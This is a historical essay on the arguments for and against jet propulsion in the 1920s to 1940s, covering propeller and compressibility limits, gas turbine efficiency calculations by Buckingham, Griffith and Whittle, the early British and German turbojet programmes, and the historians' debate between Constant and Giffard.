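The claim about engine weight rests on the cube law and on an assumption about how much an engine must weigh per horsepower, since nothing in a piston engine fails as the aircraft nears the speed of sound. Good engines around 1940 weighed very roughly 1.2 pounds per horsepower. At that rate, the imaginary fighter needs an 1,800-pound engine to fly at 400 mph. At 500 mph, with a propeller efficiency of 60%, it needs one of about 4,700 pounds, in an aircraft that might have weighed 7,000 pounds with the smaller engine. The true requirement would be higher still, because the extra weight would need more lift, which brings more drag, and the larger engine would need more fuel and cooling air.

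Engineers could have done this calculation at any time in the 1920s. The cube law was beyond dispute, but an engine's weight per horsepower could change. The American Liberty engine of the First World War had weighed about two pounds per horsepower, so the figure had already fallen a long way, and nobody had a theory of how far it could fall. If engineers had halved it again, the engine for 500 mph would have weighed about 2,350 pounds, which is heavy for a fighter but not absurd.

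Before the jet existed, engineers could show that flying faster would require more and more engine weight, but not at what speed a piston engine would become impossible. I think the strongest form of the argument is that the two losses compound each other. The propeller wastes a growing share of the power just when the aircraft needs much more of it.

### The Volta conference and the airframe's own limit

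Becker writes that in 1927 few people understood that the airframe would run into the same trouble near the speed of sound as the propeller. Advanced fighters flew at about 200 mph, and people would not seriously discuss a 500-mph aeroplane for another six or seven years.

Researchers came to understand the airframe's problem through pictures. In about 1933 Stack and Eastman Jacobs, who ran the section at NACA's Langley laboratory, fitted a high-speed tunnel with a schlieren system, which uses lenses to make differences in air density visible. They first tested a cylinder about half an inch thick and saw shock waves on it when the air stream was moving at only 0.6 times the speed of sound. Langley's leading theorist, Theodore Theodorsen, dismissed the waves as an "optical illusion" because the stream was subsonic. Pictures of a wing section soon showed that a shock formed shortly after the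 air reached the speed of sound at some point on the surface, and that the flow separated behind it. Briggs and colleagues had supposed this in 1925, apart from details of the mechanism.

Jacobs presented the results in Italy in 1935, at the fifth Volta conference, on high speeds in aviation. For the occasion, Langley had tested a wing section in a new 24-inch tunnel, photographing the flow and measuring the surface pressure simultaneously. *The Compressibility Burble and the Effect of Compressibility on Pressures and Forces*, a NACA report on this work, reports 54 measuring points.

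Jacobs also derived a way to predict the critical Mach number, the flight Mach number at which air somewhere on the surface first reaches the speed of sound. Designers need only the lowest pressure on the surface at low speed, which they can measure in an ordinary wind tunnel. In the modern version of the calculation, a section where the pressure drops by 0.6 of the dynamic pressure (½ρV²) has a critical Mach number of about 0.69, and one where it drops by 0.3 has a critical Mach number of about 0.78. Designers could therefore anticipate the trouble and postpone it by choosing shapes that speed the air up less.

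When Becker arrived at Langley in 1936, the staff put the probable upper limit for aeroplanes at about 550 mph. A supervisor explained that beyond that speed, drag would increase "like throwing out an anchor". Two years later, the staff tested a model of the DC-3 airliner at up to 450 mph, far above its cruising speed, and found that the drag of the engine covers began to rise sharply at about 350 mph. Yet Stack had calculated that, despite an 18% increase in drag and some loss of propeller efficiency, a specialised racing aircraft with a propeller could reach about 525 mph, which was only about 25 mph below the supposed limit for all aircraft.

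The airframe's limit also weakened the case for the jet, because a new engine would not stop shock waves from forming on the wings. Dickinson expected jet propulsion to raise the speed of existing aircraft only to about 550 mph at 20,000 feet. For the jet to have a larger advantage, designers also had to change the wing.

At the Volta conference, the German engineer Adolf Busemann had already proposed sweeping wings back to reduce their drag at supersonic speeds, and German researchers later applied the idea to flight just below the speed of sound. But Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978), in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, point out that when the jet engine was first conceived, nobody had suggested using sweep to delay the drag rise. They call it fortuitous that the two inventions appeared at about the same time. The first military jets had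 straight wings and met the same rise in drag as the fastest propeller fighters, but they had more thrust to overcome it.

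## The theoretical case for and against the jet engine

The case against the propeller did not establish that another engine could do better. The turbojet depended on the gas turbine, which inventors had been trying to make useful since the late eighteenth century, with little success.

### Why early gas turbines gave little power

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air at roughly constant pressure. Hot gas takes up more room than cold gas at the same pressure, so it does more work expanding through the turbine than the compressor used to compress the air. The difference is the useful output.

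The trouble is that the difference is small. A steam plant has to pump water into its boiler, but water barely compresses, so the pump uses hardly any of the power. In a gas turbine, the compressor may need half of what the turbine produces, even if neither wastes anything. Real turbines deliver less than the ideal amount of work, and real compressors need more, so the losses reduce the output from both sides:

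net work = turbine efficiency × ideal turbine work − ideal compressor work ÷ compressor efficiency

Suppose air enters at 15°C, the compressor raises its pressure by a factor of a little more than four, and the gas reaches the turbine at about 600°C. For each kilogram of air, an ideal turbine then produces about 300 kilojoules of work and an ideal compressor uses about 150, which leaves 150. If both components are 85% efficient, the turbine produces 255 and the compressor uses 176, which leaves 79, about half as much. If both are 65% efficient, the turbine produces 195 but the compressor requires 231, so the engine can't keep itself turning. The turbine produces just enough work to drive the compressor when both efficiencies are about 71%.

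Early machines fell short of that threshold or barely passed it. Sanford Moss of General Electric led American gas turbine research before the First World War. According to Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born*, even the best of his designs needed four times the fuel of a piston engine to produce the same power. *The Gas Turbine* (1927), a paper for British naval engineers, treats the idea as extremely attractive but notes that many attempts had failed to produce an efficient and reliable engine.

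A turbine can extract more work from hotter gas, so one way to get more work from the engine was to burn more fuel. But hotter gas weakens the blades. Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, says the main argument against the gas turbine was that too little work was left after losses at the temperatures available metals could withstand. Whittle accepted the temperature limit, but thought other engineers had too readily assumed that the losses were inevitable.

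### Griffith's theory of blades

Griffith, a scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, had already given a reason to expect smaller losses. His 1926 report *An Aerodynamic Theory of Turbine Design* treated each blade as a small wing and concluded that the blades in existing compressors were stalled. When a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, it stalls: the flow breaks away from the surface, lift falls and drag rises. Compressor blades are especially prone to stalling because they push air from low pressure to high, and the slow layer of air next to the blade may not have enough energy to keep moving forward.

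If stalled flow caused much of the loss, designers could avoid that loss by choosing the right shape and angle for each blade. Howell (1976), in *Griffith's early ideas on turbomachinery aerodynamics*, writes that the report explained how to do this and gave formulae for the efficiency of compressors and turbines. He writes that Griffith believed both could exceed 90%. With both at 90%, the example engine would have 103 kilojoules left per kilogram of air. Howell also writes that, even on fairly optimistic assumptions about materials and temperatures, the gas turbine needed very high efficiencies to compete with the piston engine on fuel consumption.

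By 1929, Griffith's colleagues had tested the theory on a small rig with one row of moving compressor blades and one row of moving turbine blades, and had measured efficiencies of up to 91%. This was good evidence that a well-shaped blade wastes little energy, but one row of compressor blades raises the pressure only slightly. A working engine of this type needed many rows, each suited to the flow from the one before, and the rig could not test that.

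Griffith's theory made the gas turbine credible, but he did not argue for the jet. He wanted the turbine to drive a propeller, and in November 1929 he calculated that a 500-horsepower engine of this kind would perform much better than existing piston engines.

### Whittle's argument from altitude

Whittle started from the requirements of the aircraft. In a thesis he wrote in 1928 as a cadet at the Royal Air Force college, he argued that an aircraft would have to fly very high to combine great speed with long range.

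Lift and drag both depend on air density multiplied by the square of the speed, so where the air is a sixteenth as dense as at sea level, an aircraft can fly four times as fast with the same lift and drag. Whittle later calculated that a 2,000-pound aeroplane would fly most economically at 125 mph at sea level and at 500 mph at 69,000 feet, with 111 pounds of drag in both cases. Since the work needed to cover a distance is the drag multiplied by that distance, the faster flight would take no more work per mile.

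Flying at that height would take four times the power, but an ordinary piston engine there takes in only about a sixteenth as much air by weight. Flying high therefore required a different engine. Whittle discussed jet propulsion and gas turbines in his thesis, but did not think of using a gas turbine to produce the jet until 18 months later. In the meantime he considered a jet with a compressor driven by a piston engine, and gave it up after calculating that it would weigh as much as a conventional engine of the same thrust.

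Whittle came to think that a gas turbine would work better in a high-flying jet than anywhere else, partly because the air at high altitude is cold. Compressing air by a given ratio takes work proportional to its absolute temperature. At −53°C, the ideal compressor work in the example falls from 150 to about 115 kilojoules per kilogram, while the ideal turbine work stays at 300 if the maximum temperature and the pressure ratio are the same.

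| Efficiency of compressor and turbine | Net work with air at 15°C (kJ/kg) | Net work with air at −53°C (kJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | −36 | 18 |
| 75% | 25 | 72 |
| 85% | 79 | 120 |
| 90% | 103 | 142 |

At 65% efficiency, the engine can run only in cold air, and then only barely. At 85%, cold air increases its output by half.

The aircraft's speed also reduces the work the compressor has to do, because air slows down in the intake and its pressure rises, with little loss. In Whittle's design for 500 mph, this alone would have raised the pressure by 48%.

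A jet also loses less energy in the turbine, which has to extract only enough work to drive the compressor. The rest of the expansion takes place in the nozzle, which wastes very little. In the sea-level example with 85% efficiencies, a turbine that handled the whole expansion would leave 79 kilojoules for a propeller shaft, while a jet with a perfect nozzle would get 92. This advantage only enlarges an existing surplus, so the jet still needed a reasonably efficient compressor and turbine.

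Despite these advantages, a jet wastes a lot of energy in its wake at low speeds. With an exhaust at 600 metres per second, its propulsive efficiency is only 0.31 at 250 mph, compared with 0.59 at about 560 mph.

In October 1935 the consulting engineer M. L. Bramson checked Whittle's calculations for a group of investors, in a report that Engineering Case Library's *"This Must Be Done!" (B)* reprints. At 500 mph and 69,000 feet, the engine would turn 36% of the fuel's energy into energy of the jet, and 48% of that would do useful work on the aircraft, for an overall efficiency of about 17%. At 125 mph at sea level, the figures were 23% and 19%, or 4.5% overall. The engine would be nearly four times as efficient in the conditions Whittle intended it for.

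The most doubtful assumption behind these figures was that the compressor would be 80% efficient and the turbine 75%. Whittle recalls that most people thought 65% would be a lucky result for the compressor, and the first engine did perform far below expectations when testing began in 1937. But Bramson had also calculated that high-altitude flight would still be possible if both components were only 60% efficient, although the overall efficiency would fall to about 9% and the engine would have to handle roughly twice as much air.

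### Buckingham's calculation

More than a decade earlier, a calculation of similar quality had produced a very unfavorable result for the jet. Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US Bureau of Standards, completed it for the Army in 1922, and NACA published it as Report 159. NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (2023), a history of the agency's engine laboratory, describes it as typical of expert opinion at the time.

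In *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, Buckingham considered an engine in which a piston engine, rather than a turbine, would drive a piston compressor that fed air to a combustion chamber and nozzle. Buckingham assumed that the air started at sea-level pressure and found that the compressor should raise that pressure seven- to tenfold, which was too much for the rotating compressors of the day. The mixture would be 15 pounds of air to each pound of fuel, about the same as in a car engine.

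Such a rich mixture burns very hot, and the exhaust would leave at about a mile a second, or 3,600 mph. At a flight speed of 250 mph, exhaust that fast gives a propulsive efficiency of only 13%. Buckingham compared the jet engine with an ordinary engine that burned half a pound of fuel per horsepower-hour and drove a propeller that was 70% efficient at every speed.

At 250 mph, the highest speed then foreseen, the jet would use about four times as much fuel as an engine and propeller for the same useful power. It would also be heavier, because up to about that speed, compressing the air would take a larger engine than turning a propeller. Buckingham estimated that the engine and compressor together would weigh at least 50% more per horsepower than an ordinary aircraft engine. He saw no prospect that jet propulsion of this kind "will ever be of practical value, even for military purposes".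 He added that an aeroplane taking off on a jet of flame at 2,500°F would be unwelcome at airfields.

Buckingham carefully tested whether a less efficient compressor or greater heat losses would change his result, found that neither mattered much, and thought his fuel figures were probably right to within 20%. His verdict on this engine was probably right, since Whittle later rejected the piston-driven compressor for much the same reason. But it did not apply to an engine with a light rotating compressor, or to an aircraft that flew much faster than 250 mph.

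Buckingham's own tables show the jet's disadvantage shrinking as speed rises. The first three rows below follow from those tables, and the last two extend the same equations to 500 mph.

| Flight speed | Propeller efficiency | Fuel used by the jet, relative to the propeller |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mph | 70% | 5.2 times |
| 250 mph | 70% | 4.2 times |
| 350 mph | 70% | 3.1 times |
| 500 mph | 70% | 2.3 times |
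| 500 mph | 40% | 1.3 times |

The last row uses the propeller efficiency that Dickinson later thought was close to the limit at speeds above 500 mph at 20,000 feet. At that efficiency, most of the jet's disadvantage disappears without any improvement to the jet itself.

Whittle's engine was also much better suited to propelling aircraft than Buckingham's. It was designed to use about 70 pounds of air per pound of fuel, so its exhaust was cooler and slower, at about 1,600 mph. At a flight speed of 500 mph, the slower exhaust doubles the propulsive efficiency, from 24% to 48%. Buckingham had considered using more air, but concluded that producing the jet would then take more extra energy than the slower exhaust would save.

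In February 1939, engineers at NACA's Langley laboratory reopened the question of jet propulsion because propeller aircraft were approaching speeds that Buckingham had not thought reasonable. Ellis and Brown report in *NACA Investigation of a Jet-Propulsion System Applicable to Flight* that near 500 mph, the compression ratio made surprisingly little difference to overall efficiency. Higher compression turned more of the heat into energy of the jet, but the faster jet lost more energy in its wake, which almost exactly cancelled the gain. An engine therefore did not need the heavy compressor that had counted strongly against Buckingham's design.

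The Langley engineers still chose a piston engine to drive their compressor. They considered a gas turbine, but the piston engine burned less fuel and was already dependable, and they did not want to test two experimental machines at once. This was a sensible way to learn about jet propulsion, but it gave up the weight saving that made Whittle's version attractive.

### The 1940 committee and the weight of turbines

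An American committee dismissed the aircraft gas turbine altogether, also because of its weight. In 1938 a US naval officer, Warren Noble, sent home an enthusiastic account of the gas turbines that Swiss firms were developing for locomotives and power stations. The Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into them. The Academy's committee submitted its report, *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion*, on 10 June 1940, more than nine months after a turbojet aircraft had flown in secret in Germany.

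The committee wrote mainly about ships, but historians usually quote what it wrote about aircraft. It estimated that aircraft piston engines weighed about 1.1 pounds per horsepower and that a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower, even at the higher temperatures engineers expected to reach soon. If that had been right, no plausible gain in efficiency could have made up for the jet engine's extra weight.

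The estimate was wrong by a factor of about ten. Hawthorne (1978), in *Aircraft propulsion from the back room*, reports that the Whittle engine that first flew in May 1941 weighed about 700 pounds and gave about 850 pounds of thrust at take-off. Useful power is thrust multiplied by airspeed, so the engine's weight per horsepower depends on how fast the aircraft flies. If the engine kept its thrust in flight, it delivered about 540 useful horsepower at 240 mph, the speed the aircraft reached that day, or 1.3 pounds of engine per horsepower. At 500 mph, the figure would be 0.6. A piston engine at 1.1 pounds per horsepower, with an 80% efficient propeller, weighs about 1.4 pounds per useful horsepower, not counting the propeller's weight.

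The committee's range makes sense for the turbines its members could have inspected. Industrial firms built those to run for years on solid foundations, where weight hardly mattered, so the range was a poor guide to how light a turbine could be. A turbine's power depends on how much gas passes through it and how fast, and Whittle planned to get more than 3,000 horsepower from a single wheel about 16 inches across, all of it to drive the compressor.

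In 1935 Bramson had approached the same question by considering how the proposed engine would work. Its moving parts only rotated, and did so very fast, which favoured a small engine, and it needed no radiator, cooling fins or propeller. Bramson had no engineering drawings to check Whittle's weight estimate of 500 pounds, but concluded that even the first complete engine would be light enough for a useful flight test. This reasoning was less precise than the committee's, but it led to the right answer because it was based on the proposed engine instead of existing ones.

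### How the assumptions decided the verdict

Buckingham, Griffith and Whittle all applied the same laws of thermodynamics and mechanics. They reached different conclusions because they considered different engines and assumed different speeds, altitudes and component efficiencies.

The choice of speed mattered because the case for the jet depended on how inefficient propellers would be at that speed. Buckingham's figures imply that a good piston engine turned about 27% of its fuel's energy into shaft power. With a 70% efficient propeller, its overall efficiency would be 19%, slightly better than the 17% that Whittle calculated for the jet at 500 mph and 69,000 feet. With a 40% efficient propeller, it would be only 11%. The jet was therefore clearly more fuel-efficient only if propellers lost roughly as much efficiency as Dickinson expected. Otherwise, its advantages were its low weight and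 its ability to work at heights where a piston engine would lose most of its power.

An engineer in 1930 could not look up the figures needed to assess the jet engine. The speed of future aircraft had to be forecast, and it depended partly on whether anyone built a better engine. Griffith's colleagues had shown that a small rig could test the efficiency of a row of blades at modest cost. The weight of a complete engine was harder to establish because nobody had designed one for flight, and the only convincing way to determine it was to build the engine.

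## Who built the first turbojets, and why

In the mid-1930s three small groups in Britain and Germany set out to build turbojets. Their leaders were an air force officer studying at Cambridge, a young physicist and an airframe designer, none of whom had a background in building aircraft engines.

### Whittle and Power Jets

Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930 but had no money to build an engine. The Air Ministry turned the idea down because it thought the practical difficulties of a gas turbine were too great. Mortimer's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine* reports that Griffith had advised the ministry that the proposal deserved no further attention. Whittle also approached several firms during 1930. He recalls that most agreed with the ministry, and that the industrial depression was probably a bad time to offer an expensive idea. He gave up hope of building the engine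 and let the patent lapse.

In May 1935 two former air force officers, Rolf Dudley-Williams and J. C. B. Tinling, offered to look for money for Whittle's engine. Through Bramson they reached the investment bankers O. T. Falk and Partners, who wanted an independent engineer's report before paying for anything. Whittle did not want to show the details to another engineer, so, according to the Engineering Case Library, Bramson gave up a share in the venture so that he could write the report himself. The backers formed a company, Power Jets, in March 1936 and put in £2,000.

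The Air Ministry allowed Whittle to spend six hours a week on Power Jets' business. It saw so little military use for the engine that it did not ask for secrecy, and in October 1936 it refused the company a research grant, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) reports.

British Thomson-Houston, a maker of industrial turbines, built most of the engine. Whittle wanted a single compressor wheel to raise the pressure about fourfold, though he knew of none that had raised it more than two and a half times. He looked for help with combustion at a trade fair, where most of the burner firms thought his requirements far too stringent. He would have preferred to test each part separately, but that would have been too slow and expensive, so the company built a complete engine at once.

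The engine ran under its own power at the first attempt, on 12 April 1937, and accelerated out of control to about half its design speed. It did this several times before Whittle found that fuel had been collecting in the combustion chamber. By late August the engine had reached 13,600 revolutions per minute, against a design speed of 17,750. The factory's chief engineer then forbade running it above 12,000 in the open workshop. Combustion was poor and the compressor performed worse than Whittle had hoped, but he found the tests encouraging. Serious official support came only in the summer of 1939, when the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, David Pye, saw the engine run. The ministry then agreed to buy it and to order a version for flight.

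### Von Ohain and Heinkel

Hans von Ohain, a physics student at Göttingen and a keen glider pilot, first flew in a propeller aircraft in the autumn of 1933. The noise and shaking badly disappointed him, according to *Das Jet-Zeitalter begann in Göttingen* (2011), an article by DLR, the German aerospace centre. In a lecture printed in *Kultur & Technik* (1981), von Ohain recalled deciding that an engine with a continuous flow of air would run more smoothly than one with pistons. At first he hoped to avoid moving parts, but he found such an engine too hard to calculate reliably and turned to a gas turbine.

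Von Ohain then estimated how the engine would perform at 800 kilometres per hour (about 500 mph). It would weigh perhaps a third as much as a piston engine and propeller, but would be only about half as efficient, so it would need about twice as much fuel. If the piston engine and propeller weigh W and their fuel weighs F, the jet and its fuel weigh about W/3 + 2F, which is less than W + F as long as F is less than two-thirds of W. He recalled that the warplanes of the time carried much less fuel than that, so the exchange looked favourable.

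Max Hahn, a car mechanic, built a model in a Göttingen garage at von Ohain's expense. When they tested it in 1935, long flames shot out of the turbine because the fuel was not burning in the combustion chamber. Von Ohain could not afford to develop a better one. His professor, Robert Pohl, found the theory sound and offered to recommend him to any company he liked. Von Ohain chose Ernst Heinkel, who built airframes and had a reputation for being wild about speed. Koos (2002), in *Die Entwicklung des ersten flugfähigen Strahltriebwerks der Welt*, adds that von Ohain expected the established engine makers to be unenthusiastic about new ideas.

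Work at Heinkel's factory in Rostock began in April 1936. The smallest industrial burners von Ohain could find were about twenty times too large for an aircraft, so he put off the problem by running the first engine on hydrogen, which burns much faster than petrol. Heinkel's memoirs date the first run to September 1937, but Koos, working from company documents, puts it around the end of February or beginning of March that year. The engine therefore probably ran a few weeks before Whittle's, but Whittle's burned liquid fuel from the start, as an aircraft engine would have to.

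Heinkel next asked for an engine that weighed 660 pounds and gave 1,760 pounds of thrust. The one that flew in August 1939 weighed about 790 pounds and gave about 1,100 pounds of thrust. Heinkel paid for all the work out of company funds, and in May 1938 only 23 people were working on the project.

The two efforts may not have been entirely separate. Von Ohain said he first heard of Whittle's patent in 1937, from the German patent office. But the patent had been public since 1931, and *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* states that German trade officials in London sent copies to research establishments and manufacturers in Germany. Mortimer suspects that people at Göttingen talked about it. Even if they did, that shows only that von Ohain could have heard of the patent before 1937.

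### Junkers, Farnborough and the United States

Herbert Wagner, who ran aircraft development at Junkers, started a third project in 1936. His team of about a dozen specialists chose an axial compressor, which pushes air backwards through many rows of blades. Whittle and von Ohain used centrifugal compressors, in which a spinning wheel flings the air outwards. An axial engine can be slimmer and more efficient, but von Ohain thought that it was much harder to build and that Wagner's team therefore had no chance of moving quickly.

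The German Air Ministry wanted engine firms to develop turbojets. In 1939 it gave a contract to the engine division of Junkers, where Anselm Franz had been developing superchargers. Much of Wagner's team left for Heinkel, and Franz started over with a deliberately cautious axial design, the Jumo 004, which first ran in October 1940 and later powered the Me 262. Although outsiders had started turbojet work in Germany, the engine that the country built in the thousands came from an experienced engineer at an engine firm.

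In Britain, the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough had the best theory of compressors but did little with it for several years after 1930. Its engineers returned to the gas turbine in the second half of the decade, at first to drive a propeller, and later helped the engineering firm Metropolitan-Vickers build an axial jet. Mortimer credits the founding of Power Jets with prompting Farnborough to act, and reports that Farnborough did not decide in favour of a turbojet until 1939.

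No American turbojet was close to running when General Henry Arnold, the head of the army's air forces, saw the British work in the spring of 1941. General Electric then built engines from Whittle's design. *History in the Making* (Woolley, 2019), an article for General Electric, describes Whittle's arrival in New York in June 1942 to help the company catch up. An American jet flew that October.

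### Constant's outsiders

Constant thought it was no accident that people from outside the engine industry started the first turbojet projects. As Budrass (2018) summarises his argument in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, the turbojet's four creators were Whittle, von Ohain, Wagner and Helmut Schelp, an official who promoted jets within the German Air Ministry. They knew enough aerodynamics to see that propellers and ordinary wings would perform badly at high speed. Engine firms employed people who knew how to improve piston engines and had little reason to study aerodynamics.

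The firms' behaviour partly supports this. British companies turned Whittle away in 1930, and Schelp had to persuade German ones to take an interest. Roy Fedden, Bristol's chief engine designer and one of the most respected in Britain, judged that a useful turbojet was at least ten years away. Von Ohain said in 1981 that by 1935 the engine industry had ideal reasons to start developing engines for fast flight, but failed to recognise them.

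But Fedden's estimate was defensible. Britain's first jet fighter entered service in July 1944, more than fourteen years after Whittle's patent application, even though the war had sped up the work. A manager who expected a ten-year wait, and whose customers wanted better piston engines, could reasonably leave the turbojet to someone else. The firms may have understood the argument and still had better uses for their money. Heinkel, by contrast, sold aircraft, and would gain from a faster one whoever made the engine.

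The American case is harder for Constant to explain. NACA's engineers understood the propeller's coming problems as well as anyone in Europe, yet they chose a piston engine to drive the compressor of their own jet, and the National Academy of Sciences committee dismissed the aircraft gas turbine in 1940. To pursue the turbojet, people evidently had to believe that someone could make a light and reasonably efficient turbine, as well as know that the propeller would fail.

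### Giffard's revision

The historian Hermione Giffard disputes most of this picture in *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016). She tells the story backwards, from production through development to invention, because she thinks historians have paid far too much attention to invention. She writes that "well-established insiders, not outsiders" were the most successful at turning the turbojet into a usable machine (quoted in Budrass). According to Benson's summary of her argument in *Book Reviews* (2019), the insiders' experience with earlier engines helped them more than it held them back.

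Rolls-Royce is her best example. Its Merlin was among the finest piston engines ever made, so the company had much to lose, yet it took over developing Whittle's engine from the car maker Rover and turned it into the Welland, which powered the first British jet fighter. *Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations* (Cattani, Mastrogiorgio and Carignani, 2024) traces how Rolls-Royce reused its existing resources. A firm that knows how to make compressors has engineers, tools and test equipment that it can move to a new kind of engine. Power Jets could design an engine but had no factory able to make it in quantity. Rolls-Royce went on to build an axial turbojet, a turboprop and the first turbofans, which are jets with a large fan that sends extra air around the core of the engine.

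Giffard's account of Germany is more contentious. By the end of the war, German firms had built almost 6,500 turbojets and British firms about 745. Giffard argues that Germany turned to the turbojet because its industry had failed to produce better piston engines for its fighters, and the turbojet was a cheaper substitute that needed less skilled labour and smaller amounts of scarce materials. The usual explanation is that Germany had better technology or more foresight. Enslaved concentration camp prisoners built many of the engines in tunnels in the Harz mountains, alongside V-2 rockets. In her view, the designers had adapted the engine to such conditions, which made it less reliable and less safe.

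Russell's review of *Making Jet Engines in World War II* gives some of the book's figures. A Jumo 004 took 700 hours of labour to build, compared with 3,000 for a piston engine, although by the end of the war BMW had cut the labour for some of its piston engines to 1,250 hours. The Jumo needed an overhaul after 25 hours of running, and the Welland after 150. Poor quality kept about a third of the German jet engines from ever entering service.

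Budrass, a historian of the German aircraft industry, argues that the Jumo 004 was neither shoddy nor adopted in desperation. In February 1939, before any jet had flown, the German Air Ministry planned to spend about 25 million marks (roughly £2.3 million) on rocket engines and turbojets in 1940 and 1941. By comparison, Power Jets received £1.3 million from the British government between 1939 and the end of 1943. At the meeting that approved mass production on 25 May 1943, the official in charge of engine development called the Jumo 004 technically more mature than any piston engine. Budrass also points out that Germany had an alternative, because its engineers had found a way to fit a more powerful piston engine into an existing fighter, the Focke-Wulf 190.

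The Jumo's short life seems less of a drawback in light of another of his figures. A Focke-Wulf 190 on the western front in 1942 lasted an average of 25 flying hours before it was lost or damaged beyond repair, so an engine that could run for 100 hours was largely wasted on it. The same figure also helps in judging Giffard's claim about labour. An Me 262 needed two Jumos, which took 1,400 hours of work to build. That is less than half the work needed for a piston engine that took 3,000 hours, but slightly more than for one of BMW's less labour-intensive engines. The saving therefore depends heavily on which piston engine the Luftwaffe would otherwise have used, and Giffard acknowledges that she used figures for bomber engines. This objection does less to weaken her point about skill, since Germany could find unskilled labour much more easily, and its managers exploited people who could not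 refuse.

In her reply, *What is technical success?*, Giffard (2018) concedes that she may have used the word "Ersatz", or substitute, too freely, but denies belittling German engineering. She claims that officials knew the turbojet was inferior to existing piston engines in some crucial respects, and that the Luftwaffe would have kept its piston engines if they had not been so costly to make and improve. She also rejects Budrass's view that nobody could build such a sophisticated machine under death camp conditions, citing research on other complex products that prisoners made. She and Budrass disagree less about fuel than they seem to, since both hold that Germany decided on jets first and switched fuel production towards diesel afterwards, which means that a shortage of aviation petrol did not drive the decision.

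Giffard's explanation of why production grew so fast is more convincing. An official's praise for an engine at a meeting about whether to build it is weak evidence that it was reliable, and the quality problems in service are stronger evidence that it was not. But shortages in 1943 came too late to explain why von Ohain built a model in 1935 or why the ministry set aside money in February 1939. Constant's explanation could still be right for those earlier decisions.

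### What the inventors wanted

Whittle wanted speed, range and altitude together. His 1928 argument began with the advantages of thin air, and the loss of engine power at altitude troubled him at least as much as the propeller did. The Guardian (1998) attributes to him the same dislike of noisy piston engines that motivated von Ohain. He may well have felt it, but it was not part of the case he put to investors or of his 1945 account.

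Bramson's report makes that case with two reasons why ordinary aircraft could not fly at 69,000 feet: a supercharger would use too much power, and the propeller would have to be impracticably large. Neither reason mentions the speed of sound, but the second probably depends on it. The air at that height is a sixteenth as dense as at sea level. A propeller on an aircraft flying four times as fast can give the same thrust there without being any larger, provided it also turns four times as fast. But even if its tips went round at only 100 metres per second at sea level, they would have to go round at 400 at that height, where sound travels at about 295. Keeping the tips below the speed of sound would require a much bigger propeller. Investors in Power Jets were therefore paying, in part, for a way around the propeller's predicted failure, even if nobody explained to them why it would fail.

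Von Ohain, by contrast, wanted smooth flight, and nothing in his account suggests that shock waves on propeller blades gave him the idea. In his 1981 lecture he gave the usual case against propellers and piston engines at high speed, but as background to 1935. He described his own interest as starting two years earlier, with noise and vibration. The estimate that a jet would weigh a third as much persuaded him to go on. That is a prediction of superiority, the other half of Constant's definition, and it would have been a good reason to build the engine even if propellers had worked perfectly at 500 mph. His recollections date from decades later, though, and he could easily have improved the story of his disappointing flight over the years.

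Wagner's case is less certain. He was an airframe designer who knew aerodynamics well, which fits Constant's description, but by most accounts he first considered a turbine that would drive a propeller. Griffith and the Farnborough engineers also wanted a turbine to drive a propeller. If these men had seen the propeller as the main problem, they probably would not have started with designs that kept it. The gas turbine attracted them because it promised more power for less weight and fuel.

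The clearest evidence that the predicted limit mattered comes from Willy Messerschmitt, who needed engines for his fighters. In March 1938 he reported to the German Air Ministry on a proposed 24-cylinder piston engine of about 2,350 horsepower. According to Budrass, he wrote that he did not need an engine of that size for his fighters and would not use it if he had it. His reasons were that the drag of an ordinary wing rose too fast near the speed of sound, the propeller lost efficiency, and the engine weighed too much. He asked for a new approach to both engines and airframes. This is almost exactly Constant's argument, and Messerschmitt made it before any turbojet had flown. Within a year the ministry had its budget for jets and rockets, and Budrass thinks it pursued them with more determination than the British did because more people in Germany understood the problem.

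By March 1938, however, Whittle and von Ohain had run engines and Wagner's team was at work. The predicted failure of the propeller gave the German government a reason to fund a technology that existed in prototype. The prediction contributed to Whittle's reasoning, probably did not start von Ohain's, and had little to do with Farnborough's. The idea of a turbojet did not depend on the prediction either. The Frenchman Maxime Guillaume patented an axial turbojet in 1921, when fast aircraft were a distant prospect, but nobody built it.

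### What war demand explains

Military funding might explain much of the story without any theory of propellers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Jet Age in Review* quotes von Ohain as saying in 1978 that the driving force was "not necessarily the war, but definitely the military". Neither Guillaume nor Alf Lysholm, who proposed a turbojet in Sweden in about 1933, had military funding. The British and German programmes grew large only after their governments had begun preparing for war or were fighting one.

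But demand for faster warplanes does not by itself favour the turbojet. A government that expects to fight soon has good reason to buy the engines it can get soonest, and both governments spent far more on piston engines than on jets. Budrass argues that the British ministry supported jets only as long as they did not interfere with piston engine production, and that the British project sped up only after the Allies had met German jets in combat. Someone still had to give a reason to pay for an untried engine as well as the proven ones, and the reason given in Bramson's report and in Messerschmitt's came from theory.

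War explains the timing and the scale better. Without it, Power Jets might have continued for years on small private investments, and Heinkel's engine might have remained an expensive demonstration. The Spectator (1951) said that British engineers would probably not have had a jet fighter by 1944 if they had not known about the German work. It added that the air force's insistence on speed and altitude had advanced the jet and held back the piston engine, which might otherwise have had some years of useful development left.

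## How piston engines and propellers outlasted the prediction

Engineers continued to improve piston engines until the mid-1950s, almost two decades after the first turbojets ran, and airlines kept buying large piston airliners until about 1958. Manufacturers still fit propellers to regional airliners and military transports, usually with a gas turbine to drive them. Two of the largest makers of jet engines are now developing a new kind of propeller for airliners as fast as today's.

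### Superchargers

At 30,000 feet the air is 37% as dense as at sea level, so a piston engine without a supercharger to pump in extra air loses well over half its power there. The crankshaft usually drives the supercharger through gears, which uses some of the engine's power. A turbocharger instead gets its power from a turbine in the exhaust.

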